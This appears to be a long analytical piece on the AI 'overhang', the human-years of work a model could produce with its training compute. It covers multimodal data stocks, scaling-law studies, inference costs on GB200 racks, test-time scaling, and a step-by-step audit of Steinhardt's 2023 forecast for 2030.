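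Sound can be turned into tokens with a similar dictionary. *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) uses a tokenizer that produces 40 tokens per second of audio. For video, *Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026) takes one frame per second and treats each frame as an image. DNA is already a string of four letters. At one token per letter, a human genome is about 3 billion tokens, and grouping the letters in sixes would cut that to half a billion.

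A one-hour lecture at 160 words a minute produces a transcript of about 12,800 tokens. The audio is 144,000 tokens at 40 tokens a second, and the video is 921,600 tokens at one frame a second and 256 patches a frame. Training on the video therefore adds 72 times as much to the overhang as training on the transcript, though the words probably contain most of what the lecturer teaches.

Published token counts for a single image also differ widely. Epoch AI lists a 2024 tokenizer that needs 32 tokens for a small image, GPT-4o, for which OpenAI charges for 255 tokens per 512-by-512 image, and the Chameleon model, which used 1,024 for an image of that size. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu et al., 2026) allowed up to 1,536. Epoch AI expects the number to fall as tokenizers improve, which would lower the overhang. A developer who went from 1,024 tokens an image to 32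 and kept the same images would remove 97 percent of what those images had added to the ratio.

Some developers process images with a separate network, called an encoder, before passing them to the main model. If they train the encoder too, training takes more than 6N FLOPs per image token, but text-only requests don't use the encoder. If the encoder is a tenth the size of the main model and images make up half the training tokens, the overhang for text work would be about 5 percent above 3D.

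### Epoch AI's estimate for 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated how much data of all kinds a developer could have for one training run in 2030. The 80 percent interval runs from the equivalent of 400 trillion tokens to 20 quadrillion (a quadrillion is a thousand trillion). The estimate starts from four stocks:

- Text: about 500 trillion tokens on the indexed web, growing by half by 2030.
- Video: about 10 trillion seconds. YouTube has some 14 billion videos averaging 615 seconds, and Epoch AI doubts that the rest of the internet holds much more.
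- Images: about 10 trillion, since people take roughly a trillion photographs a year.
- Audio: 500 billion to 1 trillion seconds that don't largely duplicate other data, or 50 to 100 trillion tokens.

Epoch AI's central guess is that each image or second of video is equivalent to 22 text tokens. The guess is based on a tokenizer that encodes an image as 32 tokens, each chosen from 2,048 visual patterns. Each of these tokens carries 11 bits of information, compared with 16 for a token from a typical text dictionary of 65,536 entries, so 32 visual tokens hold as much as 22 text tokens. At that rate, the 20 trillion images and seconds of video come to 440 trillion tokens. Epoch AI calls the rate extremely rough and gives a range of 2 to 290. It then ran a simulation that varied the data stocks, the tokens per image, the share of data good enough to use and the number of passes over it.

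According to Epoch AI, multimodal data (anything beyond plain text) could plausibly triple the supply. Its central figures support closer to a doubling, because the 440 trillion covers images and video together, while the tripling seems to count each as equal to text. The figure of 22 is also better suited to measuring information than compute. A chip runs a forward pass for each of the 32 tokens, however small the dictionary, so the central estimate of the stock of images and video is 640 trillion tokens when calculating the overhang.

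With R = 3D, the range of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens gives an overhang of 4.6 million to 228 million human-years, compared with a ceiling of 3.4 million human-years for natural text alone.

The top of the range requires several generous assumptions at once. Epoch AI's illustration starts with 2 quadrillion tokens of text, plus 40 trillion images and seconds of video at 100 tokens each, for a total of 6 quadrillion tokens. It then assumes that this stock doubles by 2030, that filtering removes 80 percent of it, and that the developer trains on the remaining 2.4 quadrillion tokens ten times.

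Two thirds of those tokens are visual, and repeating visual data seems to help little. Khandelwal and colleagues found that passes beyond the second add almost nothing for images or sound. Five passes over 5 billion tokens did worse than one pass over about 15 billion different ones. Under the formula that Muennighoff and colleagues fitted to repeated text, the five passes would be equivalent to about 23 billion different tokens. A developer who made ten passes over the text in Epoch AI's illustration but only two over the images and video would process 11 quadrillion tokens, less than half as many as in ten passes over all the data.

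Developers would probably run out of compute before they ran out of data. Epoch AI expects power and chips to limit the largest training run in 2030 to about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, that run would use about 820 trillion tokens and have an overhang of 9.3 million human-years. Using 20 quadrillion tokens with the same compute would require training a 1.7-trillion-parameter model on 12,000 tokens per parameter, far more than anyone has reported for a large model.

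### Telescopes and genomes

In his 2023 forecast, Steinhardt listed new kinds of data among the factors that could make the overhang deviate from the square-root rule. He said their effect was unclear but would probably increase the overhang, and he did not estimate by how much. He expected developers to look for any large dataset once text ran short, and customers to want models that could explain things like proteins in words. His biggest examples were astronomy, which he said would soon produce exabytes of data a day (an exabyte is 10¹⁸ bytes), and genomics, at about 0.1 exabytes a day.

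Raw volume is a very poor guide to how much a model could learn. At four bytes per token, roughly the rate for English text, one exabyte is 250 quadrillion tokens, so a single day of astronomy data would exceed the top of Epoch AI's range more than tenfold. But much of what a telescope records is noise or the same patch of sky again, and genomes are mostly copies of one another. Epoch AI notes that at most 0.4 percent of the human genome varies between people, and puts all genetic data at tens of trillions of tokens once duplicates are removed. It left astronomical data out of its estimate, though it allowed that such sources might help.

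Tens of trillions of tokens would still matter to today's developers. Training a developer's main language model on thirty trillion tokens of genomes would add about 342,000 human-years to its overhang, nearly as much as the whole overhang of Kimi K2.5. If the developer trained a separate biology model instead, that model would have its own overhang and the language model's wouldn't change.

### How many tokens per parameter

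For text models, Chinchilla scaling implies that the overhang grows about tenfold when training compute grows 100-fold. Researchers have recently repeated the Chinchilla experiments with models that learn from text and images together. The table shows the overhang growth that their results imply.

| Study and type of data | D grows as C to the power | Overhang after 100 times the compute | Tokens per parameter after 100 times the compute |
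|---|---|---|---|
| Shukor and colleagues, mixed data, ordinary models | 0.47 | 8.8 times | 0.8 times |
| Shukor and colleagues, mixed data, mixture-of-experts | 0.66 | 21 times | 3.9 times |
| Tong and colleagues, text, ordinary models | 0.53 | 11 times | 1.3 times |
| Tong and colleagues, images, ordinary models | 0.63 | 18 times | 3.3 times |
| Tong and colleagues, text, mixture-of-experts | 0.59 | 15 times | 2.3 times |
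| Tong and colleagues, images, mixture-of-experts | 0.64 | 19 times | 3.6 times |
| Wu and colleagues, text, mixture-of-experts | 0.35 | 5 times | 0.25 times |
| Wu and colleagues, multimodal data, mixture-of-experts | 0.31 to 0.38 | 4 to 6 times | 0.2 to 0.3 times |

Shukor and colleagues trained 457 models and found that ordinary ones scale much like text models. Tong and colleagues found that images need far more data than text. A likely reason is that Shukor's models only produce text about images, while Tong's also generate images.

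According to Tong and colleagues, a dense model's need for image data relative to text grows 14-fold between 1 billion and 100 billion parameters. If the two needs are equal at 1 billion parameters and text stays at 20 tokens per parameter, the larger model would need 2 trillion tokens of text and 28 trillion of images. Its overhang would be 342,000 human-years, instead of 22,800 with text alone. With their exponents for mixture-of-experts models, the need for images relative to text grows only about fivefold over the same range of active parameters.

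Wu and colleagues' exponents are the outliers, and they are low even for text. Wu and colleagues measured each model's loss at many points along a single training run, which may have skewed their results, as Hoffmann and colleagues argued it had skewed Kaplan's. Without their exponents, the table suggests that adding images would either leave the growth of the overhang about the same as for text or roughly double it.

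Khandelwal and colleagues trained mixture-of-experts models on text, images and audio in 268 experiments. They also found that parameters and tokens should grow together for text and images, but for audio they recommend larger models rather than more tokens. Scaling audio models this way would add little to the overhang. All these studies used models with at most a few billion active parameters, so applying their results to the largest models is a long extrapolation.

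### Whether the extra tokens teach anything useful

Tong and colleagues ran the most direct test. They trained one model on 520 billion tokens of text and another on the same amount of text plus 520 billion tokens of video, which doubled the overhang from 1.6 trillion tokens to 3.1 trillion. The second model predicted ordinary web text slightly better than the first and a less familiar collection of notes slightly worse. Text helped image generation much more than video helped language. Adding text to a fixed amount of visual data consistently improved the images that the model generated.

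Wu and colleagues found a larger benefit. When multimodal tokens equalled 30 percent of the text tokens, a model could reach the same loss on text with about 10 percent less text compute, though its total compute was 17 percent higher. Each FLOP spent on multimodal data therefore replaced a little over a third of a FLOP spent on text. Some of the benefit may come from the captions and articles that accompany the images. The models also got better at spatial reasoning problems posed entirely in words.

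Khandelwal and colleagues report less encouraging results. Text and images interfered with each other, and images interfered strongly with audio. When they continued training a finished text model on a mixture that was only one fifth text, its loss on text jumped and didn't settle. The loss did settle when the mixture was four fifths text.

Developers may not need many image tokens to train a model that generates good pictures. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) reports that image generation came close to its best with surprisingly little image data in a search over data mixtures, using training runs of a trillion tokens. Tong and colleagues found that a model needed only about 1 percent robot-navigation data to become competitive at predicting what a robot would see next, because it had already learned most of the skill from general video and text.

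For this reason, developers probably wouldn't fill most of a training run with images just because text is scarce. In the mixtures that Epoch AI cites, images made up 37 percent of the data for Chameleon, 17 percent for Qwen-VL and reportedly 15 percent for GPT-4. A 37 percent share gives a model 1.6 times the overhang it would have from the same text alone, and a 15 percent share gives it 1.2 times. Demand for good video generators could raise the share of visual data, but developers might train those generators separately. As of 2024, the pure vision model trained with the most compute in Epoch AI's records had used about a hundredth as much as leading language models.

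Tong and colleagues' results give developers some reason to combine text prediction and image generation in one model. At 10²¹ FLOP, their ordinary joint model did slightly better than separate models at both tasks. The mixture-of-experts version did slightly worse than the separate model on text. These differences are so small that customer demand probably matters more to the decision.

### Why human-years fail for pictures

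Training on image tokens adds to the amount of text a developer could process later with the same compute. If a model trains on 20 trillion text tokens and 10 trillion image tokens, it could read or write 90 trillion tokens of text with the compute used for training, or 342,000 human-years. The conversion is as good as for any other text model, although the image third of the training may have done little to improve the model's writing.

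Converting tokens to human thinking time at 500 tokens a minute doesn't work for pictures or sound. The lecture video's 921,600 tokens count as 31 hours of thought, but a person watches the lecture in one hour. At that rate, the 228 million human-years at the top of Epoch AI's range would cover 7.4 million years of video if used entirely for watching it. Speech is overcounted too, because a minute of talking takes 2,400 audio tokens, compared with about 213 for the same words as text.

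For image generation, the conversion to human time can err in the other direction and come out too low. Tong and colleagues' model starts with random noise and refines the whole image in 25 steps. At 256 tokens per image, that is 6,400 forward passes, which count as 13 minutes of human thought, and few people could paint a detailed picture in that time. DNA has no human pace for comparison, because nobody reads a genome by hand. Reading one a letter at a time would count as about 12 human-years.

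Attention also makes each forward pass take more compute on long recordings. In a model with GPT-3's dimensions, attention over the whole lecture video would take about six times as much compute as the parameters do. If the developer had trained that model only on short clips, its overhang for hour-long videos would be about a seventh of 3D.

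## From tokens to finished work: what running a model costs

If a developer trains a model with enough compute for R forward passes, using the same amount of compute to run the model may produce less than R tokens' worth of human work. Chips are much less efficient at generating text than at training, and a model often generates far more tokens than a person would need to think through the same job.

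### Why writing is slow

To run a forward pass, a chip has to move the model's parameters from its memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic. In training, it can use each parameter on thousands of tokens per fetch, so the speed of the arithmetic limits how fast the chip can process tokens. The same is true when the model reads a prompt, because all the tokens are available from the start. But when the model writes, each token depends on the ones before it, so for a single user the chip has to fetch the parameters again for every token. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read its memory, then limits the speed.

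Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives figures for Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter model from Moonshot, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. Each second, the rack can perform 720 quadrillion 4-bit operations and read 576 terabytes from memory. If K2.6 has 32 billion active parameters, as Kimi K2.5 does, the arithmetic for one token takes about 0.09 microseconds. Reading those parameters, at half a byte each, takes 28 microseconds, or about 300 times as long.

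Developers get around this by serving many users at once. Their tokens go to different experts, so the rack has to read all trillion parameters. That takes about 0.9 milliseconds, but hundreds of users share the time. The rack can also process some users' prompts while it generates replies to others, which keeps both the memory and the arithmetic circuits busy. For prompts of 8,000 tokens and replies of 1,000, Epoch AI calculates that total output rises until the rack has about 870 users, after which each new user only slows down the others.

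Another method, speculative decoding, uses a small model to guess several tokens ahead. The large model then checks all the guesses in one pass. This roughly triples the speed at which the large model generates text, but it doesn't speed up prompt processing, so total output rises by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

Attention doesn't benefit from sharing in the same way, because each user needs a separate store of intermediate results. The system keeps these results for every earlier token so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new one. For K2.6, the store takes up about 280 megabytes after 8,000 tokens and 4.5 gigabytes after 128,000. The rack's memory could hold the stores for about 46,000 of the shorter texts but only 2,900 of the longer ones. Reading the store for a 128,000-token text takes almost 8 microseconds per new token, nearly 90 times as long as the arithmetic on the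 parameters.

### What low utilisation does to the overhang

To estimate how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run, Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 5 to 30 percent of their peak speed in inference, a range based partly on its own estimates for Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-R1. Denain and Wu's range for pretraining was 15 to 35 percent.

If the chips run at 25 percent utilization in training and 10 percent in inference, they need 2.5 times as long to run R forward passes as they took to train the model. In the time that training took, Kimi K2.5's overhang would therefore be multiplied by 0.4, shrinking from 348,000 human-years to about 139,000. But both utilization ranges are wide, so the correct multiplier could be anywhere from 0.14 to 2.

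The K2.6 calculation has a firmer basis because Epoch AI adjusted it to match 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5 on Nvidia chips, collected by the research firm SemiAnalysis. In the best fit, the chips reached 65 percent of their peak arithmetic speed and 30 percent of their peak memory bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per step. The adjustment lowered the rack's estimated output from over 600,000 written tokens per second to 400,000.

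Longer prompts reduce output much further. Epoch AI estimates that all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion tokens per second with 8,000-token prompts, 6 billion with 25,000-token prompts and 500 million with 128,000-token prompts. The longer prompts represent the workloads of agents, in which a model works through a task in many steps and reads files and results along the way.

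The table applies these estimates to Kimi K2.5, whose overhang is 91.5 trillion tokens. This assumes that longer prompts slow a GB200 rack as much as they slow the whole stock of chips. It also assumes that the same rack would train the model at 25 percent of its 8-bit speed (the 8-bit speed is half the 4-bit speed). Moonshot may have used quite different chips.

| Tokens read per 1,000 written | Share of 4-bit peak | Read and written in the training time | Written only | Written only, in human-years |
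|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 32% | 234 trillion | 26 trillion | 99,000 |
| 25,000 | 28% | 203 trillion | 7.8 trillion | 30,000 |
| 128,000 | 11% | 84 trillion | 0.65 trillion | 2,500 |

With the two shorter prompts, the chips process more than twice as many tokens as the overhang. This is partly because most of their work is on prompts, which they process efficiently, and partly because of the lower precision. Storing a parameter in 4 bits instead of 8 halves the data the chips must read and doubles the GB200's peak speed, though rounding parameters too coarsely makes a model worse. With 8-bit inference, the totals would be roughly half as large.

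The tokens a model writes are a better measure for comparison with human thought than the tokens it reads, and it writes far fewer than R. The last row is probably too pessimistic for agents, because most of an agent's prompt at each step is text the model has already processed. If the developer stores the attention results, the model doesn't have to process that text again.

Newer hardware is narrowing the gap between training and inference. Epoch AI estimates that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips shipped has grown by a factor of 4.0 to 4.5 a year, while computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.4. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, capacity for running agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in the year to late 2026, while 8-bit computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6.

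### Trading copies for speed

A developer can also give up some total output to make each copy of a model faster. In Steinhardt's 2023 forecast, *What will GPT 2030 look like?*, a model can run k² times faster at a k-fold loss of throughput, the total number of tokens processed per second. Each fast copy takes the place of k³ slower ones. The developer does this by spreading each forward pass across more chips, which then spend more of their time exchanging results. In an earlier post, *How fast can we perform a forward pass?*, Steinhardt warned that dividing the number of operations in a forward pass by the speed of one chip gives the wrong time, because several chips can share the work.

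Steinhardt expected models in 2030 to work at 5 times human speed, and used k = 5 to raise this to 125 times. Throughput falls to a fifth, so the chips do 360,000 human-years of work in the time they would have done 1.8 million. He wrote that 360,000 copies could each do a year's work in three days, but this contradicts his own rule. If the chips can run 1.8 million copies at 5 times human speed, they can run only 14,400 at 125 times. Those copies would do 14,400 years of work in three days and need 2.4 months to do 360,000. The extra speed helps when one copy has to take many steps in order, but it reduces the total work done.

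Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* gives the same rule, that speed quadruples for each doubling of cost per token, and finds that network latency, the delay in sending even a small message between chips, limits how far speed can be raised this way. With the 5-millisecond delay in the K2.6 calculation, a model could take at most 200 steps per second, which at one token per step is 24 times human thinking speed. Speculative decoding might raise this to about 72 times, still well short of 125. Chips designed for fast inference may do better.

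### How many tokens an hour of work takes

A person thinking at Steinhardt's 380 words a minute gets through about 30,000 tokens in an hour. Models usually need more than that. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gives models software tasks and records how long people take on the same ones. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to a million tokens on such a task, which Epoch treated as an hour of human work. That is between 3 and 33 times the person's 30,000 tokens.

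The next table converts Kimi K2.5's overhang into working years of 2,000 hours, assuming that the model needs as many tokens as GPT-5. The last column uses only the 7.8 trillion tokens that the chips could generate in the training time if each prompt were 25,000 tokens long.

| Tokens per hour of human work | Working years, whole overhang | Working years, tokens written in the training time |
|---|---|---|
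| 30,000 (human thinking speed) | 1.5 million | 130,000 |
| 100,000 | 460,000 | 39,000 |
| 1 million | 46,000 | 3,900 |

So 1.5 million working years could be 4,000 to 40,000. This range is rough. Epoch AI prices all of GPT-5's tokens at the rate for written text, so if some of them came from prompts, the last column subtracts too much. Failed attempts, on the other hand, use tokens without finishing anything. The number of tokens also depends heavily on the kind of work. GPT-5 translates text with far fewer tokens than a person would need at thinking speed, so the overhang in human-years is too low for translation.

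Usage figures from 2026 are only indirect evidence of how many tokens a piece of work takes. Epoch AI cites reports that some Apple engineers are allowed to spend up to $300 a day on tokens, enough for about 5 million written tokens at the prices of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or about a million written tokens per employee per day if models read 25 tokens for each one they wrote. Both figures fall within the 800,000 to 8 million tokens that an eight-hour day would take at GPT-5's rate. But Apple's figure is a spending limit, and neither figure shows how many hours of human work the tokens replaced.

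A model may be unable to finish a job even with more tokens. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that it had tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and that none met the standard it expects of employees. If a model can't do a job reliably, the number of hours in the overhang means very little.

### Using inference to save on training

Developers can make up for less training by using more tokens per task at inference. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) compares several ways of doing this, including having a model try a problem many times and keeping the best answer, letting it reason step by step, and having a game-playing program search more possible moves.

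How much training compute a developer can replace with extra inference compute depends mainly on whether someone can check the answers easily. For most language tasks, Villalobos and Atkinson expected that using 10 to 100 times the compute per answer could cut training compute by about a factor of 10. For programs with automatic tests and for formal proofs, a developer can generate enormous numbers of attempts, and a million times the inference compute could replace a thousand times the training compute. They estimated that combining methods could save a factor of 100 to 1,000 at most, because the savings from similar methods tend to overlap.

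They also offered a rule of thumb that one inference takes about the square root of the training compute. If so, R would also be about the square root of C. This is close for GPT-3, whose overhang is 1.6 times the square root of its training compute, but the multiple is 5.5 for Chinchilla and 38 for Kimi K2.5. The rule described models from before overtraining became common, and it would badly underestimate the overhang today.

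In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) looked for the same trade-off in newer models. He wrote it during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Such a ban would be easier to evade if developers could replace training with inference. He combined benchmark results from the testing firm Artificial Analysis with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, grouped the models by compute and by tokens used, and averaged the ten best scores in each group.

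His main estimate is that reducing training compute by a factor of 10 increases the inference needed by a factor of 10^1.4, or 25. It comes from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. To score 70 percent, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, and those trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300. But these token counts differ by a factor of only 14, or about 10^1.16.

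The comparison also counts tokens instead of FLOP, and a smaller model takes less compute per token. Suppose a developer trains a compute-optimal model with a tenth of the compute, so that N and D both shrink by a factor of 3.2. The overhang shrinks by the same factor. On a given set of chips, the developer can run 3.2 times as many tokens through the smaller model, but each task takes 14 to 25 times as many tokens. The chips therefore complete about a fifth to an eighth as many tasks as they would with the larger model. If the developer also has only a tenth of the chips, because training needed no more, they complete between a 45th and an 80th as many.

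The exchange rate varies widely between tasks. Ruiloba Portilla compared OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with gpt-oss-120b, which took nine times as much compute to train. Extra tokens raised the larger model's score about five times as fast as the smaller one's on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, which tests the use of software tools. On the benchmarks he examined, scores for models from every period levelled off beyond some number of tokens, though newer models could usually use more tokens before that happened.

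The data are limited because few models have both published token counts and known training compute, and the compute figures for most closed models are estimates. Models in different compute groups may also differ in age and training method, and these differences could explain part of the apparent effect of compute. The analysis leaves out repeated attempts followed by checking, where Villalobos and Atkinson found the largest savings.

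### Repeated attempts and overtraining

Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, worked out how much smaller a model should be if its developer plans to sample many answers to each question. They added a term for the number of attempts, k, to Hoffmann and colleagues' formula:

L(N, D, k) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β + G / k^γ

Here L measures failure on a task, where success means that at least one attempt is right, and the other letters are constants fitted to data. The developer has one budget for training, 6ND, and another for each token of an answer, 2Nk. If the inference budget is fixed, the number of attempts k equals that budget divided by 2N, so a model half the size gets twice as many attempts. Making the model larger therefore lowers the penalty for small size but raises the penalty for few attempts.

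The researchers fitted this formula, and a second one that predicts accuracy directly, to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. Under both formulas, the best model is much smaller and trained on much more text than under Chinchilla scaling. To test this prediction, they trained 21 heavily overtrained models. At the same training and inference budgets, the best of these beat the best Chinchilla-style model on all eight tasks. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, a 37-million-parameter model was right 49.9 percent of the time, compared with 27.3 percent for a 455-million-parameter model.

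Based on the stated budgets, the smaller model trained on about 115 billion tokens and made about 27 attempts per question, while the larger one trained on about 9 billion tokens and made two. The smaller model's overhang is therefore 12 times as large, but that model also uses 12 times as many tokens per question. The compute used to train either model would therefore answer the same number of questions, and the benefit of the higher R in this case is better answers.

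Counting a task as solved if any attempt is right assumes that someone can pick out the right attempt without extra work, which is realistic for a program with good tests but rarely for an essay. Roberts and colleagues also chose tasks simple enough for models with under a billion parameters, and some scores were still tiny, such as the better model's 0.14 percent success rate on one set of school science questions. Fine-tuning weakened the case for overtraining slightly but didn't reverse it. Whether the result holds for models hundreds of times larger is unknown.

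### Fewer copies when a capability first appears

Ord argues in a discussion of governance that if developers reach a new capability mostly by using more inference, they will be able to run fewer copies of the first model that has it. If inference per task rises 100-fold, the developer can run the new model on only 1 percent as many tasks as if the same improvement had come from pretraining, or run the same number of copies at a hundredth of the speed. Ord uses Amodei's estimate of "millions" of copies. Amodei also estimated that models work at 10 to 100 times human speed, so copies slowed this much could be slower than people.

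Ord's rough figures for a model like GPT-4 are 10¹³ training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer, which give an overhang of 30 trillion tokens, or 30 billion answers. At 100,000 tokens per answer, the overhang is 300 million answers, a hundredth as many, although the training data and R haven't changed.

Ord expects this to lessen the initial impact of the first systems that match people at most work. If these systems cost more than the people they could replace, researchers could study them and governments could see them demonstrated before they changed the economy. Many people had previously assumed that such systems would cost much less than human labour from the start, so developers could make large profits and spend them on renting chips to run more copies.

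For rough estimates, Ord treats each tenfold increase in inference compute as equivalent to 0.7 orders of magnitude more pretraining compute. This implies that cutting pretraining compute tenfold requires about 27 times as much inference compute, close to Ruiloba Portilla's figure of 25. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Ord based his rule partly on Villalobos and Atkinson. He also suggested that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might match one trained with 10²⁷ if it used 10,000 times the inference compute. Ruiloba Portilla's plateaus make that doubtful for most tasks, and they also limit how much inference compute is useful.

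Part of the growth in tokens doesn't support Ord's argument. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates spending more on the same task from doing larger tasks. If a model uses 100 times as many tokens on a job that would take a person 100 times as long, the cost per hour of human work stays the same, and so does the overhang when converted to hours of work. The post concludes that most recent progress probably didn't come from an unsustainable rise in inference.

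Costs also fall quickly once a capability exists. In February 2026, Epoch AI responded to Ord with a rough estimate that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 43 million tokens to solve 27 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million for the same score. Each GPT-5.2 token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold.

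Other estimates are higher but vary enormously. Ruiloba Portilla found that the cost of reaching a given score on Artificial Analysis's combined index fell by a median factor of 73 a year. When he gave more weight to the better-measured trends, the factor was 32,000 a year, but it dropped to 27 after he removed one group dominated by the expensive o1 model. Epoch AI had earlier found that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, also found rapid declines, but noted that much of the progress on difficult benchmarks had required more expensive models.

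The 5-to-10-fold estimate seems the safest for planning, and even that may be too high for real work. Developers cut costs partly by training small models to imitate large ones. Epoch AI notes that these models tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere, and that below some size they may be unable to handle complicated tasks. Prices also fall when chips get cheaper or sellers accept lower profits, but this doesn't help a developer get more from chips it already has. Those chips can finish more work only if the model needs fewer tokens per task, or if a smaller model or better software lets them process more tokens.

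Falling costs shorten the period that Ord describes, but they don't remove it. If costs fall by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, offsetting a 100-fold increase in inference takes two to three years. During that time the developer would have far fewer copies than the number calculated from R, and it might move on to a newer model that is just as expensive to run.

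## The 2023 forecast for 2030, step by step and against the record

Steinhardt's forecast for 2030 estimates R itself, so it makes no deduction for slow chips or long answers. His central figure was 1.8 million human-years, and he gave 50 percent odds that the true value would fall between 400,000 and 10 million. He thought this range was probably too narrow, because it covered only his main line of reasoning.

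He started from GPT-3's overhang and scaled it up:

| Step | Factor | Running total in human-years |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | | 3,400 |
| Training compute grows 33,000-fold, so the overhang grows by the square root | 180 | 620,000 |
| Correction for GPT-3's poor proportions | 4 | 2.5 million |
| Allowance for scarce text, synthetic data and better training | 100 instead of 180 | 1.8 million |

Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson had estimated similar quantities and got larger numbers, mainly, Steinhardt guessed, because he allowed for a shortage of text.

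### Where the training compute came from

Steinhardt took the middle of two forecasts that differed by a factor of 20.

The higher one, 4.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, came from a 2022 study by Besiroglu and other colleagues at Epoch AI. They used a dataset of over a hundred milestone models going back to 1952. Training compute had doubled about every 20 months before deep learning and every six months since. Spending can't outgrow the economy that quickly forever, so in their simulations growth gradually slows towards the older rate. They put 75 percent of the weight on a scenario in which the fast trend lasts about 8 more years, 20 percent on 12 years and 5 percent on 18. The range for 2030 ran from 5.1 × 10²⁶ to 3.0 × 10²⁹ FLOP. (Steinhardt gives the upper end as 3.0 × 10³⁰, apparently a slip, but it doesn't affect his central estimate.)

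The researchers called these results "projections, not predictions". They extended past trends without forecasting the price of chips or how much anyone would spend on them.

The lower forecast, 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the start of 2031, came from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. The Metaculus question, *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* (2021), covers any AI experiment. The geometric mean of the two forecasts is 1.04 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is 33,000 times GPT-3's training compute. Steinhardt rounded the mean to 10²⁸.

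Steinhardt also considered a shortcut, which was to divide Metaculus users' compute forecast by the compute for one forward pass of the largest model they expected in 2030, with 2.5 quadrillion parameters. This gives an overhang no larger than GPT-3's. He rejected the shortcut because he expected the largest model to be one like BaGuaLu, which has 174 trillion parameters, rather than the state of the art. The arithmetic supports this, since 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP would train a 2.5-quadrillion-parameter model on only about 150 billion tokens, half as many as GPT-3 had.

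### From compute to 2.5 million human-years

Multiplying GPT-3's 3,400 human-years by the square root of 33,000, about 180, gives 620,000 human-years. But scaling GPT-3 up this way keeps its ratio of 1.7 tokens per parameter, far below the Chinchilla ratio of about 20. OpenAI could have used GPT-3's training compute to train a model a quarter of the size on four times as much text, or 1.2 trillion tokens, so Steinhardt added a factor of 4.

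A factor of 4 implies about 27 tokens per parameter. At exactly 20, it would be 3.4. This explains why his 2.5 million is a little higher than a direct calculation from the square-root rule:

- D = √(20 × 10²⁸ ÷ 6) ≈ 183 trillion tokens
- R = 3D ≈ 548 trillion tokens, or 2.1 million human-years

Either figure is reasonable, since the scaling experiments don't fix the ratio that precisely.

At this stage Steinhardt gave a range of 0.8 to 9 million. The middle half of the Metaculus forecasts ran from 5 million to 660 million petaflop/s-days, a 132-fold spread. Taking the square root reduces that spread to about 11.5-fold, and he seems to have centred a range of that width on his own estimate of 2.5 million.

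### The bounds, and a multiplication that doesn't work

Steinhardt then replaced the 180-fold increase with a range by asking how far developers might depart from Chinchilla scaling. For the lower bound, he assumed that the supply of high-quality text would strictly limit dataset size. He took an eightfold increase in dataset size by 2030 from Villalobos and colleagues' 2022 study, so the overhang would also grow only eightfold. His upper bound of 300-fold assumed that developers would generate synthetic data at 2.8 times the usual training compute per token.

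He considered the lower bound too pessimistic, because developers would almost certainly find a use for ordinary web text or synthetic data. But more efficient training might reduce the compute they needed. He guessed an increase of 12-fold to 200-fold, with a central estimate of 100-fold.

The table converts these increases into human-years and training tokens, starting from GPT-3's corrected dataset size of 1.2 trillion tokens and from its actual size of 0.3 trillion.

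| Increase | Corrected start: human-years | Corrected start: tokens | Actual start: human-years | Actual start: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-fold | 109,000 | 9.6 trillion | 27,000 | 2.4 trillion |
| 100-fold | 1.36 million | 120 trillion | 340,000 | 30 trillion |
| 180-fold | 2.5 million | 220 trillion | 620,000 | 55 trillion |
| 300-fold | 4.1 million | 360 trillion | 1 million | 90 trillion |

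His stated assumptions give a central estimate of 3,400 × 4 × 100, or 1.36 million human-years, so the published figure of 1.8 million is about a third too high. To get 1.8 million, he would have needed an increase of 132-fold instead of 100-fold, or a correction of 5.3 instead of 4 for GPT-3's proportions, and he gives neither.

Steinhardt's central estimate of 100-fold is also hard to justify from its range of 12 to 200. It is close to the ordinary average of those two numbers, but he had used a geometric average for compute. The geometric average here is 49, which would have given about 670,000 human-years, so the choice of average changes the answer by about a factor of two. Steinhardt called the 100-fold a personal guess, so he wasn't bound to either average.

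The evidence for the upper bound is also weak. The language model in his synthetic-data example probably kept about half of its reasoning chains, which would lower the upper bound from 300-fold to about 210-fold.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table starts from the direct calculation of 2.1 million human-years and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Alternative | Human-years |
|---|---|---|
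| Training compute | 5.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, low end of the 2022 projection | 470,000 |
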